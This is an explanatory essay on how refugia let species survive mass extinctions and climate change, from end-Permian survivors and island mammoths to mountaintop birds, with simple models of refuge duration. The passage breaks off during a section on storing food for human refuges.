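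The model's prediction of heavier extinction at high latitudes matches the fossil record, in which at least 75% of genera outside the tropics died out. Two other possible causes, food shortage and ocean acidification, should have made extinction heavier in the tropics. In the simulation, plankton growth fell most at low latitudes. The most acidic water was near the poles, so the species least able to tolerate acid would already have been confined to the tropics, with no refuge once the water there became acidic too.

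The team estimates that heat and lack of oxygen account for more than half of the losses, with a central estimate of 72%. This is the ratio of the model's average regional loss, 67% of species, to the 93% of genera lost in the fossil record. Because the team partly fitted the model to the fossils, this estimate is weaker evidence than the pattern by latitude. But Al Aswad, Penn and colleagues (2025), in *Physiology and climate change explain unusually high similarity across marine communities*, acknowledge that the pattern's statistical significance is ambiguous. It may depend on how researchers treat genera that briefly survived the main extinction.

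The balance of causes probably varied from place to place. *Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* compares chemical records with fossils at Meishan in China, which was near the equator, and finds that temperature and plankton growth best explain the losses there. This fits Penn's model fairly well, since tropical water lost little oxygen in the simulation and warming caused most of the harm.

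Polar seas may therefore have been a better refuge for newcomers than for the species that already lived there. Eos' *How algae helped some life outlast extinction* reports that rocks formed in Svalbard soon after the extinction are rich in fatty compounds that probably came from phytoplankton. Cooler northern waters may therefore have kept producing food for animals that arrived from elsewhere. In ice age refugia, by contrast, most survivors seem to have been there already.

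### Why the survivors were the same everywhere

Movement towards the poles could explain why similar animals lived almost everywhere in the earliest Triassic sea. In *Boreal earliest Triassic biotas elucidate globally depauperate hard substrate communities*, Zatoń, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2016) studied animals that had grown on hard surfaces in East Greenland. These communities had the same composition as those at lower latitudes, where colonies of a single genus of tubeworm dominated.

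Al Aswad and colleagues measured how similar clam and snail communities were around the world. On their scale, 0 means each genus lived in only one area and 1 means every genus lived in every area. The score rose from 0.25 just before the extinction to 0.63 just after it. If there were five areas, the average genus would have gone from living in two of them to living in about three and a half.

This happened mostly because the surviving genera became much more widespread than they had been before. They had already been more widespread than the genera that died out, so extinction could also have contributed, without any animal moving, by removing genera confined to one area.

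The team simulated where the survivors could have lived, using the Metabolic Index and a minimum temperature for each species. Animals from the tropics already tolerated warm water with little oxygen. These animals spread toward the poles as the seas there warmed above their minimum temperatures, and communities became more alike, as in the fossil record. At first, the simulated communities were too similar both before and after the extinction. To match the pre-extinction fossils, the team assumed that only 40% of the animals in a place leave fossils there. The increase in similarity, which is the real test of the model, still appeared under that assumption.

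The spread of suitable habitat is therefore enough to explain the pattern, but it may not be the only cause. The model leaves out competition and predation, and the survivors might have spread anyway because so many of their competitors and predators had died. Al Aswad and colleagues point to clams such as *Claraia*, which were abundant in the Early Triassic and declined in the Middle Triassic. Warm, oxygen-poor water becoming scarcer could explain that decline, but so could the return of competitors.

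Heat tolerance may have had lasting effects on seabed life. Brachiopods (shelled filter feeders) and crinoids (relatives of starfish) were among the dominant animals before the extinction, and clams and snails took over afterwards. In *Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition*, Marquez, Penn and colleagues attribute the change to how well each group tolerated warming.

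### The tropical gap on land

On land, the tropics of the Early Triassic have yielded few fossils of four-limbed animals. Researchers disagree about how wide this gap was and how long it lasted. Guo and colleagues put it between 15°N and about 31°S, and Xu and colleagues between 30°N and 40°S. Only the second range includes North China, which was then at about 20°N.

The distribution of skeletons and footprints also shifts 10–15° towards the poles across the extinction, according to work cited in *The ecology and geography of temnospondyl recovery after the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* (Mehmood, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Deaths in the tropics alone could produce this shift, without any migration. The evidence for migration is stronger in the sea, where the same genera are found across a wider area than before.

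The gap was not complete. Mehmood and colleagues list Early Triassic fossils of four-limbed animals from the western United States, southern Europe, North Africa and South China. They suggest the gap widened during the hottest periods and narrowed between them. Xu and colleagues think some plants survived on high ground at low and middle latitudes, including parts of China and the Middle East. Animals could have lived there too without leaving a known trace, because mountains erode and seldom preserve bones.

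Temnospondyls, an extinct group traditionally classed as amphibians, were among the animals that lived near the equator. Most were half a metre to 3 metres long. They suffered badly in the extinction but soon became more diverse than before. Mehmood and colleagues compared the skulls of 99 species from the late Permian to the Early Jurassic. The most common shape was broad with a rounded snout, like those of crocodilians and giant salamanders, which eat many kinds of prey. The researchers conclude that flexible feeding helped temnospondyls live where predators that hunted only on land could not find enough food.

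The team found no sign that the extinction favoured any one way of feeding, though. Early Triassic temnospondyls also included long-snouted fish-eaters and short-skulled insect-eaters. Living in water may have mattered more than diet. Many Permian temnospondyls hunted on land, while most Triassic ones were aquatic, and large bodies of water are generally cooler than the land around them. Many lakes and rivers were short of oxygen, but adult temnospondyls could probably breathe air. They also needed little food because they were cold-blooded.

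It is less clear how well temnospondyls did in the tropics. Most of their Early Triassic fossils come from temperate latitudes. The team inferred much of the equatorial diversification from the family tree, using a method that divided the world into only three zones. This method cannot show whether temnospondyls stayed near the equator through the hottest periods or returned when the climate cooled.

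### Plants that save water

Lycophytes, the clubmosses and their relatives, did live in the hot lowlands. *CAM photosynthesis may have conferred an advantage during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* (Xu, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they survived there by saving water. Its lead author, Zhen Xu, also led the study of vegetation and climate.

Most plants open their leaf pores during the day to take in carbon dioxide, and they lose water through the open pores. In crassulacean acid metabolism, or CAM, a plant opens its pores at night and stores the carbon dioxide as malic acid. By day it closes them and uses the stored carbon to make sugar. Some plants switch to CAM only under stress.

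The first of the team's three kinds of evidence comes from the plants' relatives. The team scored 485 living and fossil spore-bearing leaves for 127 features. The lycophyte *Tomiostrobus*, which spread during the crisis, was most similar to living quillworts, some of which can switch to CAM.

Carbon isotopes provide more direct evidence, because CAM tends to leave a plant with relatively more carbon-13. In South China, tree-sized lycophytes and other plants had similar carbon isotope values before the extinction. During the crisis, *Tomiostrobus* had a value about 3.4 parts per thousand higher than other plants. By the Middle Triassic, the difference between lycophytes and other plants had shrunk to about 0.7 parts per thousand, as expected if the lycophytes used CAM less in a milder climate.

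In the team's simulations, the average daily maximum was above 40 °C at many lycophyte fossil sites, with extremes of 45 to 65 °C. Plants with ordinary photosynthesis grow best between 10 and 35 °C, but some living CAM plants can persist where the ground approaches 70 °C.

This evidence doesn't prove that the lycophytes used CAM, because a fossil cannot show whether a plant built up acid at night. Few plants from the crisis are well enough preserved to analyse, and the team had to compare lycophytes with unrelated plants, which might have had different isotope values anyway. Living quillworts also take up carbon from mud through their roots, which lowers their carbon-13 and can hide the effect of CAM. The temperature argument is weakened because some of these lycophytes probably grew on tidal shores or partly underwater, where they would have been cooler than the simulated ground. CAM is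 a plausible explanation for their survival, but shallow water and the ability to die back to an underground stem, as some quillworts do, could have helped as much.

If lycophytes relied on CAM, they may have helped to keep the planet hot. CAM plants usually grow slowly, so they would have buried less carbon and weathered less rock than the forests they replaced. They would still have removed more carbon dioxide than bare ground, and Xu, Hilton and colleagues suggest that the climate might have become even hotter without them.

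### The return to North China's rivers

Trace fossils from North China show when animals came back to one hot region. Guo and colleagues measured burrows in river and lake sediments there. Before the extinction, the burrows averaged 4.1 millimetres across. Burrows then disappear from the record until late in the Smithian, a hot period. The first to return averaged 2.1 millimetres. The animals that made them left only seven kinds of trace, all at or just below the sediment surface.

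The next rocks, about two million years younger than the extinction, record a much richer community. They contain at least 16 kinds of trace fossil, and the average burrow was almost as wide as before, at 3.9 millimetres. Some burrows went deeper than 12 centimetres. Fossil horsetails stand where they grew, beside burrows that crayfish probably made. The rocks also contain bones of meat-eaters whose bodies were 30 to 40 centimetres long, not counting the head and tail. The climate was improving by then. Fossil soils suggest about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and annual rainfall of 520–680 millimetres later in this interval.

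Guo and colleagues suggest that riversides may have been refugia, but their fossils fit recolonisation better. If the area was almost empty for most of those two million years, the animals that later filled it must have survived somewhere else, and riversides may have been the first places they could live again. South Taodonggou is a better candidate for a refugium because it recovered much faster. North China may also look emptier than it was, because much of the barren interval consists of sandstone from fast-flowing river channels, where burrows seldom survive. However, the burrows had already disappeared in the sediments below, which were laid down in calmer conditions.

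Whether this counts as a fast recovery depends on what is measured, because a working community can return long before the number of genera recovers. *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction*, which counts individual specimens and corrects for uneven collecting, finds that the variety of land vertebrates did not recover until the Middle Triassic, if at all.

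### *Lystrosaurus*

The tusked plant-eater *Lystrosaurus* is the best-known land survivor of the end-Permian extinction. Its fossils come from South Africa, Zambia, Antarctica, India, China and Russia, so researchers can compare populations that lived in different climates. They have credited its success to burrowing, torpor and early breeding.

There is good evidence that *Lystrosaurus* burrowed. *Burrowing in Lystrosaurus* (Botha-Brink, 2017) describes a young animal found in a South African burrow with its bones still in place, and signs that it had dug the burrow itself. The skeleton is Triassic, but it belongs to *L. curvatus*, the one species that Botha-Brink reports from both before and after the extinction, so the habit probably began before the extinction. Similar burrows are common in the younger rocks and may have sheltered other animals.

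A burrow protects its occupant from the afternoon heat but not from a hotter climate. In dry soil, the temperature difference between day and night at a depth of 30 centimetres is only about 2% of the difference at the surface. If the surface ranges from 20 °C at night to 50 °C in the afternoon, the burrow stays close to 35 °C. But if the average temperature rises by 10 °C and stays there, the burrow also warms by 10 °C. Burrowing could therefore have helped *Lystrosaurus* survive hot days where the average temperature was still bearable, but it could not have made the hottest lowlands habitable.

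The evidence for torpor in *Lystrosaurus* comes from its tusks, which grew throughout its life by adding layers of dentine, rather like tree rings. *Evidence of torpor in the tusks of Lystrosaurus from the Early Triassic* (Whitney and Sidor, 2020) compares tusks from Antarctica, which was inside the polar circle, with tusks from lower latitudes. The Antarctic tusks have marks of prolonged stress that resemble the effects of torpor. Whitney and Sidor call the findings preliminary, but if they are correct, torpor may have helped these animals survive the dark polar winters, when food was scarce. The genus did not depend on torpor, because populations outside the polar region survived without the same signs of stress.

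### Breeding early

*Breeding Young as a Survival Strategy during Earth's Greatest Mass Extinction* uses growth marks in bone to compare *Lystrosaurus* and its relatives in South Africa before and after the extinction. The Triassic animals were generally smaller, matured in fewer seasons and died younger. According to the study, this pattern matches the predictions of its ecological simulations.

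A simple calculation shows why breeding early helps when many animals die young. If the chance of surviving each year is s, and females start to breed at age a, a newborn female can expect this many breeding seasons:

sᵃ ÷ (1 − s)

The last two columns of the table show how many young she must produce each season to leave two on average, enough to replace herself and a mate.

| Chance of surviving each year | Seasons if breeding starts at 1 | Seasons if breeding starts at 3 | Young needed per season, starting at 1 | Young needed per season, starting at 3 |
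|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |

Starting to breed early makes a modest difference when most animals live for several years, but when half of them die each year, late breeders need four times as many young per season as early breeders. These survival rates are invented, and in reality young animals die more often than adults, but breeding early would still help most where deaths are most frequent.

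It is harder to show that early breeding explains why *Lystrosaurus* survived. Small skeletons with few growth marks could come from animals that matured early or from animals that died before they finished growing. Botha (2020), in *The paleobiology and paleoecology of South African Lystrosaurus*, notes that the two species that became abundant in the Triassic were smaller than the two Permian ones, but the size difference alone does not show whether they matured early or died young.

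*Living fast in the Triassic* reports that *Lystrosaurus* in north-western China lived longer and grew larger on average than in the south. Young animals in China sometimes stopped growing, probably when conditions were bad, and then grew fast again. *Preliminary bone histological analysis of Lystrosaurus* finds that many of the Chinese animals reached or nearly reached adulthood, whereas skeletons of that age are rare in the Triassic of Africa. It suggests that South Africa's hot, dry climate may have killed most of the animals there young. A short life was therefore not typical of the whole genus, and an ability to adjust growth to local conditions fits the evidence from both regions better than a fixed habit of breeding early.

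### Droughts and a disputed reputation

*Lystrosaurus* could still die in large numbers after the extinction. Some beds of South African rock contain the bones of many individuals and no other species. *The Disaster Taxon Lystrosaurus* (Modesto, 2020) cites a proposal that the animals gathered at floodplain waterholes that dried up from time to time. The lineage survived these droughts, though whole groups may have died in them. The deaths also make *Lystrosaurus* look more dominant than it was, because animals that die together are more likely to leave fossils than animals scattered across the countryside.

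One count puts *Lystrosaurus* at about 73% of the vertebrate fossils from this part of the South African record. An older, less careful estimate was 95%. Many researchers call it a "disaster taxon", an organism that flourishes after a catastrophe, but Modesto argues that it fits none of the published definitions. Some require a long-lived group that multiplies immediately after the extinction and is later pushed into poor habitats. *Lystrosaurus* lasted less than seven million years, which is ordinary for a genus of large animals. In South Africa it is most abundant in rock about 50 metres above the boundary, among the animals of the recovery, and there is no sign that competitors later drove it into poorer habitats.

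Other definitions require a burst of new species after the extinction, but Modesto finds that the known species of *Lystrosaurus* had already separated before it. Much of this dispute is about what to call *Lystrosaurus*, and 73% is still a very large share. But if Modesto is right, more than one lineage of *Lystrosaurus* must have survived the extinction, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

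At least one species, *L. maccaigi*, died out. Its fossils in South Africa come from Permian rocks and stop at the extinction. It was a close relative of the survivors and may well have burrowed and fed in much the same way. If it did, burrowing alone cannot explain why the others survived, and palaeontologists would have to look at differences such as its larger size.

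## How long a refuge has to last

How long a refuge has to last depends on how the stress outside changes over time. A burrow, for example, could protect *Lystrosaurus* from a hot afternoon but not from five million years of heat. A passing stress peaks and then fades, as the darkness did after the Chicxulub impact. A lasting stress rises to a new level and stays there. An intensifying stress keeps growing.

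### Pulses and presses

Ecologists similarly distinguish between a pulse and a press. Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin introduced the terms in 1984 to describe experiments. In a pulse experiment, an ecologist might remove half the snails from a pond once and watch the pond recover. In a press experiment, the ecologist would keep removing snails to hold their numbers down. *Pulse and Press Disturbances Have Different Effects on Transient Community Dynamics* (Inamine, Miller and colleagues, 2022) defines pulses as acute, discrete events and presses as continuous disturbances. A press can therefore be a lasting stress or an intensifying one, although the two place very different demands on a refuge.

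Arens and West (2008) propose in *Press-pulse* that the greatest extinctions need both a press and a pulse. They compared the share of genera that died out in 73 intervals of the Mesozoic and Cenozoic, the eras since the end-Permian extinction. Extinction was most often unusually high in intervals with both vast volcanic eruptions, which they class as a press, and an asteroid or comet impact, which they class as a pulse. Neither had a statistically significant effect alone.

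The intervals average about 3.5 million years, so an eruption and an impact in the same interval could have been too far apart to reinforce each other. The comparison also leaves out the end-Permian extinction, for which there is very little evidence of an impact. Arens and West count a sudden spread of oxygen-poor seawater as a pulse too, so their theory can accommodate that extinction, but this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Jablonski and Edie (2025), in *Mass extinctions and their rebounds*, also suspect that the worst extinctions combined several pressures. They suggest the Chicxulub impact might have done less harm if the Deccan eruptions had not been under way. If so, a refuge may have to protect a population that a press has already weakened.

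### A stress that fades

A simple model shows what each kind of stress requires. Suppose a passing stress starts at a level S₀ and fades exponentially, so that after a time t it has fallen to S₀ × exp(−t ÷ τ). The constant τ is the time the stress takes to fall to 37% of its starting level. If a population can tolerate a level S*, it has to stay in the refuge for:

waiting time = τ × ln(S₀ ÷ S*)

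If the stress starts at 20 times the tolerable level and τ is two years, the wait is 2 × ln(20), or about six years. Doubling the initial stress adds only 1.4 years, whereas halving the rate of fading doubles the wait to 12 years. The rate of fading therefore matters more than the initial severity, provided that the refuge gives enough protection at the start. In this example, it has to cut the stress to a twentieth. If it cut the stress only to a tenth, conditions inside would be intolerable for the first 1.4 years.

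Catastrophes combine stresses that fade at different rates. After the Chicxulub impact, light returned long before the sea surface warmed again. A population has to shelter until every stress it can't tolerate has faded, and its food may take longer still to recover.

### A stress that grows

Now suppose that the stress grows exponentially at a rate g, and that the refuge divides it by a protection factor f. Conditions inside become intolerable after:

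time to failure = (1 ÷ g) × ln(f × S* ÷ S₀)

Doubling f adds ln(2) ÷ g to this time, which is one doubling time of the stress. If the stress doubles every ten years, a refuge that is twice as good lasts ten years longer, whether it would otherwise have lasted 30 years or 300.

The result changes if the stress grows by a fixed amount each year or eventually levels off. In the table, the stress outside starts at the highest tolerable level and initially grows by 7% a year. In the second column, it keeps growing at that rate, doubling about every ten years. In the third, it grows each year by 7% of its starting level. In the last, it grows exponentially until it reaches 50 times its starting level, then stays there.

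| Protection factor | Exponential growth | Linear growth | Exponential growth, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 years | 130 years | 33 years |
| 20 | 43 years | 270 years | 43 years |
| 100 | 66 years | 1,400 years | Never fails |
| 1,000 | 99 years | 14,000 years | Never fails |

If growth is linear, doubling a refuge's protection factor roughly doubles how long it lasts. If growth levels off, a refuge with a protection factor above 50 lasts indefinitely, but a weaker one lasts no longer than it would have under continued linear growth.

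A refuge that "never fails" is one that the stress outside never overwhelms. Its inhabitants would still have to live there permanently, so stored food would not be enough. A disease or a run of bad years could also kill them. A population with a 1% risk of dying out each year has a 94% chance of lasting six years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting 6,000 years, its annual risk would have to average about 1 in 8,700.

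The model also assumes that the protection factor f stays constant. If f shrank by 3% a year while the stress grew by 7%, a refuge that started with f = 10 would fail after 23 years instead of 33.

### Mammoths on St Paul Island

Woolly mammoths provide two tests of how long an isolated population can last. As the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off small groups on islands that had been hills on the land between Siberia and Alaska. Mainland mammoths had mostly died out by about 10,500 years ago, but the island populations survived thousands of years longer.

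St Paul Island, in the Bering Sea, became isolated between 14,700 and 13,500 years ago. *Timing and causes of mid-Holocene mammoth extinction on St. Paul Island, Alaska* (Graham, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2016) dates the extinction of the island's mammoths to 5,600 years ago, give or take a century. The date is based on five kinds of evidence: radiocarbon dates from bones and teeth, mammoth DNA in lake mud, and the spores of three types of fungus that grow on dung. Most of these give almost the same date, which makes this one of the best-dated prehistoric extinctions.

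Space ran short first. By 9,000 years ago the island had shrunk to roughly its present 110 square kilometres. An area that small would support only about seven five-tonne mammals, according to the rule relating body size to population density. The true number was probably higher, since so few animals could hardly have lasted another 3,400 years, but it must have been small.

Fresh water seems to have run short next. St Paul has no springs or streams, and its deepest lake today, the one Graham and colleagues studied, is only 1.3 metres deep. Between 7,850 and 5,600 years ago, algae and water fleas typical of open water gave way to kinds that live in shallow or saltier water. Oxygen isotopes in the mud also suggest more of the lake was evaporating. Living elephants drink 70 to 200 litres a day, and mammoths may have needed more to keep cool in a warmer climate.

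The mammoths probably made the shortage worse. As other water sources dried up, they would have crowded around the lake and trampled the plants on its shore, letting soil wash in. The flow of soil into the lake dropped abruptly when the mammoths disappeared. The refuge protected the mammoths less as the stress grew because they were damaging it.

The case for thirst is strong, partly because the main alternatives are weak: there is no sign of people on the island before 1787, and the vegetation stayed much the same. But the lake had been deteriorating for more than 2,000 years before the extinction, so the evidence cannot show what killed the last animals, which could have been a single drought. Graham and colleagues suggest that the loss of land had left an "extinction debt", meaning the population was already too small to last but took millennia to die out.

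### Mammoths on Wrangel Island

Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, is almost 70 times the size of St Paul, and its mammoths survived about 1,600 years longer. Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* (2024) describes an analysis of 21 mammoth genomes from the past 50,000 years. Fewer than ten animals founded the island population, which soon grew to about 300 breeding animals and stayed near that size for most of the next 6,000 years.

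Standard genetic theory helps to explain how such a narrow start could be survivable. In an idealised population of N breeding animals, the share of genetic variation that remains after a number of generations is:

(1 − 1 ÷ 2N)^generations

| Breeding animals | Generations | Variation remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 94% |
| 8 | 10 | 52% |
| 300 | 200 | 72% |

How long a bottleneck lasts therefore matters as much as how small the population gets. A population of eight founders keeps most of its genetic variation if it grows immediately, but loses half if it stays at eight for ten generations. The formula leaves out new mutations and understates the loss of rare gene variants, but it fits the evidence from Wrangel, where diversity fell when the island formed and then largely stabilised.

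Stockholm University reports that harmful mutations and inbreeding affected the founders' descendants for hundreds of generations. Genetic health was the first thing known to fail on Wrangel, but its failure did not cause a steady decline in numbers. Marianne Dehasque, who led the study, told Advanced Science News that something sudden must have ended the population, perhaps a disease, a fire, or one or two years with little food. She called this speculation. Inbreeding could still have contributed, for instance by leaving the animals less able to resist a new disease.

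The "sudden" extinction of the Wrangel Island mammoths may have taken centuries. *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* describes a mammoth from 4,300 years ago as one of the last known, and Graham and colleagues put the end of the population at about 4,000 years ago. The population could have declined over several generations during the roughly 300 years between those dates.

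The islands may not have been the last places with mammoths. *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics* reports mammoth DNA in mud about 3,900 years old from the Taimyr Peninsula, on the Siberian mainland, where the ice age vegetation they fed on persisted. Other researchers dispute this date because DNA from much older carcasses can wash into younger mud. If the date is correct, the mammoths' survival depended more on suitable plants than on isolation.

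### Birds at the tops of mountains

A mountain can protect a species from warming because it is cooler higher up. But its height offsets only a fixed number of degrees, however much the climate warms, so a species that keeps moving uphill to stay cool eventually reaches the summit and can go no higher.

Freeman, Scholer and colleagues (2018), in *Climate change causes upslope shifts and mountaintop extirpations*, tested this on a forested ridge in Peru. In 2017 they repeated a bird survey done there in 1985. The forest was intact and uninhabited, but the average temperature had risen by about 0.42 °C. Temperature in the region falls by 0.55 °C for every 100 metres of elevation, so a bird would have had to move about 75 metres uphill to stay equally cool.

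At that rate, moving 100 metres uphill offsets about 42 years of warming. In 1985 the survey found 16 species only above 1,300 metres, on a ridge that reaches 1,415 metres. They could move up at most 115 metres, enough to offset about 48 years of warming. Only 32 years later, the team could not find eight of them.

Some of the eight may have been present but missed, and three were so rare in 1985 that not finding them again is weak evidence that they had gone. The other five had turned up repeatedly in the first survey. A statistical model that allowed for missed birds estimated that four of those five had probably gone, and microphones left on the ridge did not pick them up either.

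Shrinking area could explain why species disappeared before they ran out of height. The mountain is roughly a pyramid, so the area above a given level is proportional to the square of the distance to the top. A species that starts with 115 metres of height and loses 75 keeps 35% of its height but only 12% of its area. Its population could become too small to survive while the summit still has a suitable climate. The russet-crowned warbler, once the bird the team netted most often near the ridgetop, was still there in 2017, but its estimated population had fallen by 72%.

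These birds therefore ran out of space first, and their numbers fell soon after. Heat probably did not kill them directly. Freeman and colleagues note that mountain birds tolerate a fairly wide range of temperatures, and suggest that warming instead affects their insect prey or the animals that carry their diseases. *Climate, ecological dynamics, and the seasonal distribution of birds in mountains*, a modelling study, also finds that temperature has little direct effect on where birds live through the year. A species can evidently lose its refuge even when it can still tolerate the temperature there.

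Other mountain birds have responded more slowly. *Elevational Ranges of Birds on a Tropical Montane Gradient* (Forero-Medina, Terborgh and colleagues, 2011) found that 55 species elsewhere in Peru had moved up by an average of 49 metres in 41 years, a third of the 152 metres expected from the warming. The birds may tolerate the change, or their decline may only be delayed, as on St Paul. *Pacific Northwest birds have shifted their abundances upslope* reports that in south-western British Columbia, the elevation at which forest birds are most common rose by 126 metres in about 30 years, but the upper and lower limits of their ranges did not change on average. Most species there seem to be coping, although the Canada jay is declining.

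All the species missing from the Peruvian ridge still live on larger and higher mountains in the Andes. Each extra metre of height there gives species as much time as it did on the ridge, so a further 500 metres would last about 210 years if the warming continued at the same pace, and less if it accelerated. Legal protection can stop logging but not warming, and *Long-term changes in populations of rainforest birds in the Australia Wet Tropics* warns that mountain birds are in danger of extinction inside a World Heritage Area.

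### Survivors that never recovered

Some groups survive a mass extinction but never regain their former diversity and eventually die out. David Jablonski named them "dead clades walking" in 2002. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. NSF's *In Evolution Game, Survival Doesn't Equal Success* (2002) reports that, for each of the five largest extinctions, he counted marine lineages that survived it but disappeared within the next five or ten million years.

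The delay is often much longer than that. Barnes, Sclafani and Zaffos (2021), in *Dead clades walking are a pervasive macroevolutionary pattern*, examined 134 orders of marine invertebrates (an order is a large group that usually contains many genera). They found that 70 had a major loss of genera and did not recover. Half of these lasted more than 30 million years afterwards. One order, the lingulid brachiopods, has lasted more than 440 million years and is still alive.

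After the end-Permian extinction the median delay was five million years, compared with 33 million after the end-Cretaceous. The end-Permian heat also lasted about five million years, which would make sense if survivors kept dying for as long as the stress lasted. But the match may be a coincidence, because the median delay was 49 million years after the end-Triassic extinction, which most geologists also attribute to volcanic greenhouse gases. Nearly half of the 70 orders suffered their decisive loss when there was no mass extinction.

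It is hard to say what went wrong first in these groups. Low diversity alone does not seem to explain why they died out, because Jablonski found that many of the groups that later flourished had been reduced just as severely. Competition and further environmental change remain possible causes. Fossils of an order spread across the world's seas cannot show whether its last populations ran out of space, food or healthy genes.

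Recovery from one extinction also did not guarantee recovery from the next. Nautilids rebounded after the end-Permian extinction but not after the end-Triassic, and only a few species survive today. Barnes and colleagues think the conditions of each event mattered more than any built-in weakness of the group.

### Adaptation and the pace of the ice ages

The duration model leaves out one important possibility, which is that the population itself may change. If the level it can tolerate grows at a rate a, the refuge fails after:

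time to failure = ln(f × S* ÷ S₀) ÷ (g − a)

If a stress starts at the tolerable level and grows 7% a year, a refuge with a protection factor of 10 lasts 33 years if its inhabitants don't adapt. It lasts 46 years if their tolerance grows 2% a year, and 230 years if their tolerance grows 6% a year. If tolerance grows as fast as the stress, the refuge never fails. A refuge that only delays the stress can therefore be valuable if its inhabitants use the time to adapt.

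Wild animals with shorter generations can evolve heat tolerance faster. Suppose the temperature that individuals can tolerate has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and 30% of this variation is inherited. If heat kills the least tolerant 30% before they breed, the survivors tolerate about 0.5 °C more on average than the original population. Their young inherit 30% of that advantage, or 0.15 °C. A species with a five-year generation would gain 0.3 °C a decade, more than enough to keep up with the warming on the Peruvian ridge. One with a 25-year generation would gain only 0.06 °C a decade, less than half the rate needed. Even the faster species could not sustain this rate indefinitely, because selection uses up the inherited variation. Small populations have less of this variation and replace it more slowly.

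Most of the refugia that lasted through repeated ice ages probably worked differently, by letting species move short distances. The important measure is climate velocity, the speed at which a species must move to stay at the same temperature. At the end of the last ice age, the world warmed by roughly 5 °C over about 10,000 years, or 0.005 °C a decade. The Peruvian ridge has warmed by about 0.13 °C a decade. The table converts both rates into distances. It uses the Peruvian temperature gradient for mountains and a fall of 1 °C for every 150 kilometres towards the pole for plains.

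| Rate of warming | Height to climb in a century | Distance to travel across a plain in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 °C a decade | 9 metres | 7.5 kilometres |
| 0.13 °C a decade | 240 metres | 200 kilometres |

At the slower rate, even a snail could climb a mountainside fast enough to keep up, but at the faster rate, suitable temperatures would move above the tops of many ridges within a century. The ice age figure is a global average, and some regions changed much faster for short periods. But *Millennial-Scale Temperature Change Velocity in the Continental Northern Neotropics* also finds that temperature zones in northern Central America moved more slowly over the past 30,000 years than over the past 50 years. The steep mountains of central Mexico kept velocities fairly low even when temperatures changed abruptly.

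Living species still show the effect. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* notes that regions where climate zones shifted quickly have fewer mammals, birds and amphibians that live nowhere else. But some tropical areas where climate zones shifted slowly still had large changes in vegetation, according to *The Effects of Biome Stability During the Quaternary on Plant Diversity*.

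The refugium could move, as long as its inhabitants could follow. *Lineage Range Estimation Method Reveals Fine-Scale Endemism Linked to Pleistocene Stability* compared two models of where Australian rainforest persisted through past climate changes. One assumed that frogs and lizards could survive only where the forest stayed in place, while the other allowed them to follow it over short distances. The second model better predicted where distinct local lineages live today. These lineages appeared to be present only above a minimum level of stability.

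The woolly mammoth survived earlier climate cycles but still died out in the present one. Nogués-Bravo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2008), in *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth*, note that the species lived through several cycles over some 300,000 years. Its numbers may have fallen during the previous warm period, about 130,000 to 116,000 years ago, but they recovered afterwards. Most mainland populations were gone little more than a thousand years into the present warm period, so its length alone cannot explain why the mammoths did not survive this time. Human hunting is the most obvious new stress, and distance from people may have protected the island mammoths as much as the climate did.

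A place that has protected species from every past swing in climate may also fail if the next one goes further. The Dolomites of northern Italy have many plants found nowhere else, probably because the varied terrain provided cool spots in earlier warm periods. *Topography of the Dolomites modulates range dynamics of narrow endemic plants* projects that two of these plants will lose all the ground with a suitable climate within their present ranges. The climate should remain suitable on high, flat ground farther north, but the plants would have to spread there.

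## Whether such refuges could shelter people through a passing catastrophe

The argument for human refuges is an analogy with past extinctions. Lineages survived both extinctions in small, sheltered populations. People can shelter too, so some should survive a catastrophe that passes, and their descendants could resettle the world.

The survival of whole groups in past extinctions is limited evidence that humans would survive, because humans are a single species. Mammals survived the end-Cretaceous extinction as a group, but most mammal species did not, and those that did were small. On the fossil evidence alone, one species of 60-kilogram mammal would have had poor odds. Any confidence in human survival has to rest on abilities those mammals lacked.

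### People compared with past survivors

Physically, people resemble the victims more than the survivors. A 60-kilogram adult weighs twelve times the usual limit for survivors on land, can fast for weeks at most, and cannot hibernate. A ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts, while a resting 60-kilogram crocodile would use about 7.

People also breed slowly. If every woman raised four children and a generation lasted 25 years, the population would double every 25 years. A thousand survivors would then take 250 years to reach a million and almost 600 to reach eight billion. A small mammal species that doubled its numbers every year could grow from a thousand to a million in ten years.

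People's main advantage is that they can store food outside their bodies. Two years of rice for one person weighs about 440 kilograms, seven times as much as the person, and no animal could carry that much fat for its size. People also eat almost anything, and with fire, clothing and tools they live everywhere from the Arctic to the Sahara. They can also prepare for a catastrophe before it happens, whereas hibernation would have helped an animal only if the asteroid struck in the right season.

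The size of the human population also helps. Based on the rule relating body size to population density, the world's ice-free land would hold about 250 million mammals of human size. There are more than eight billion people, so even if 99.99% died, 800,000 would be left. But most people depend on farming, which an impact winter would stop.

### Food for two years and for thirty

The table shows what 1,000 people would need to store for two years, about as long as the simulated darkness lasted after the Chicxulub impact, or for thirty years, about as long as the sea surface stayed cold. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) gives the daily amount per person as 600 grams of dry rice, which provides 2,100 kilocalories, or about 5 kilograms once medicine, clothing, equipment and spare parts are included. The spoilage rate is made up.

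| Supplies for 1,000 people | Two years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Rice alone, no spoilage | 440 tonnes | 6,600 tonnes |
| Rice alone, if 5% of the remaining stock spoils each year | 460 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| All supplies, at 5 kg per person per day | 3,700 tonnes | 55,000 tonnes |

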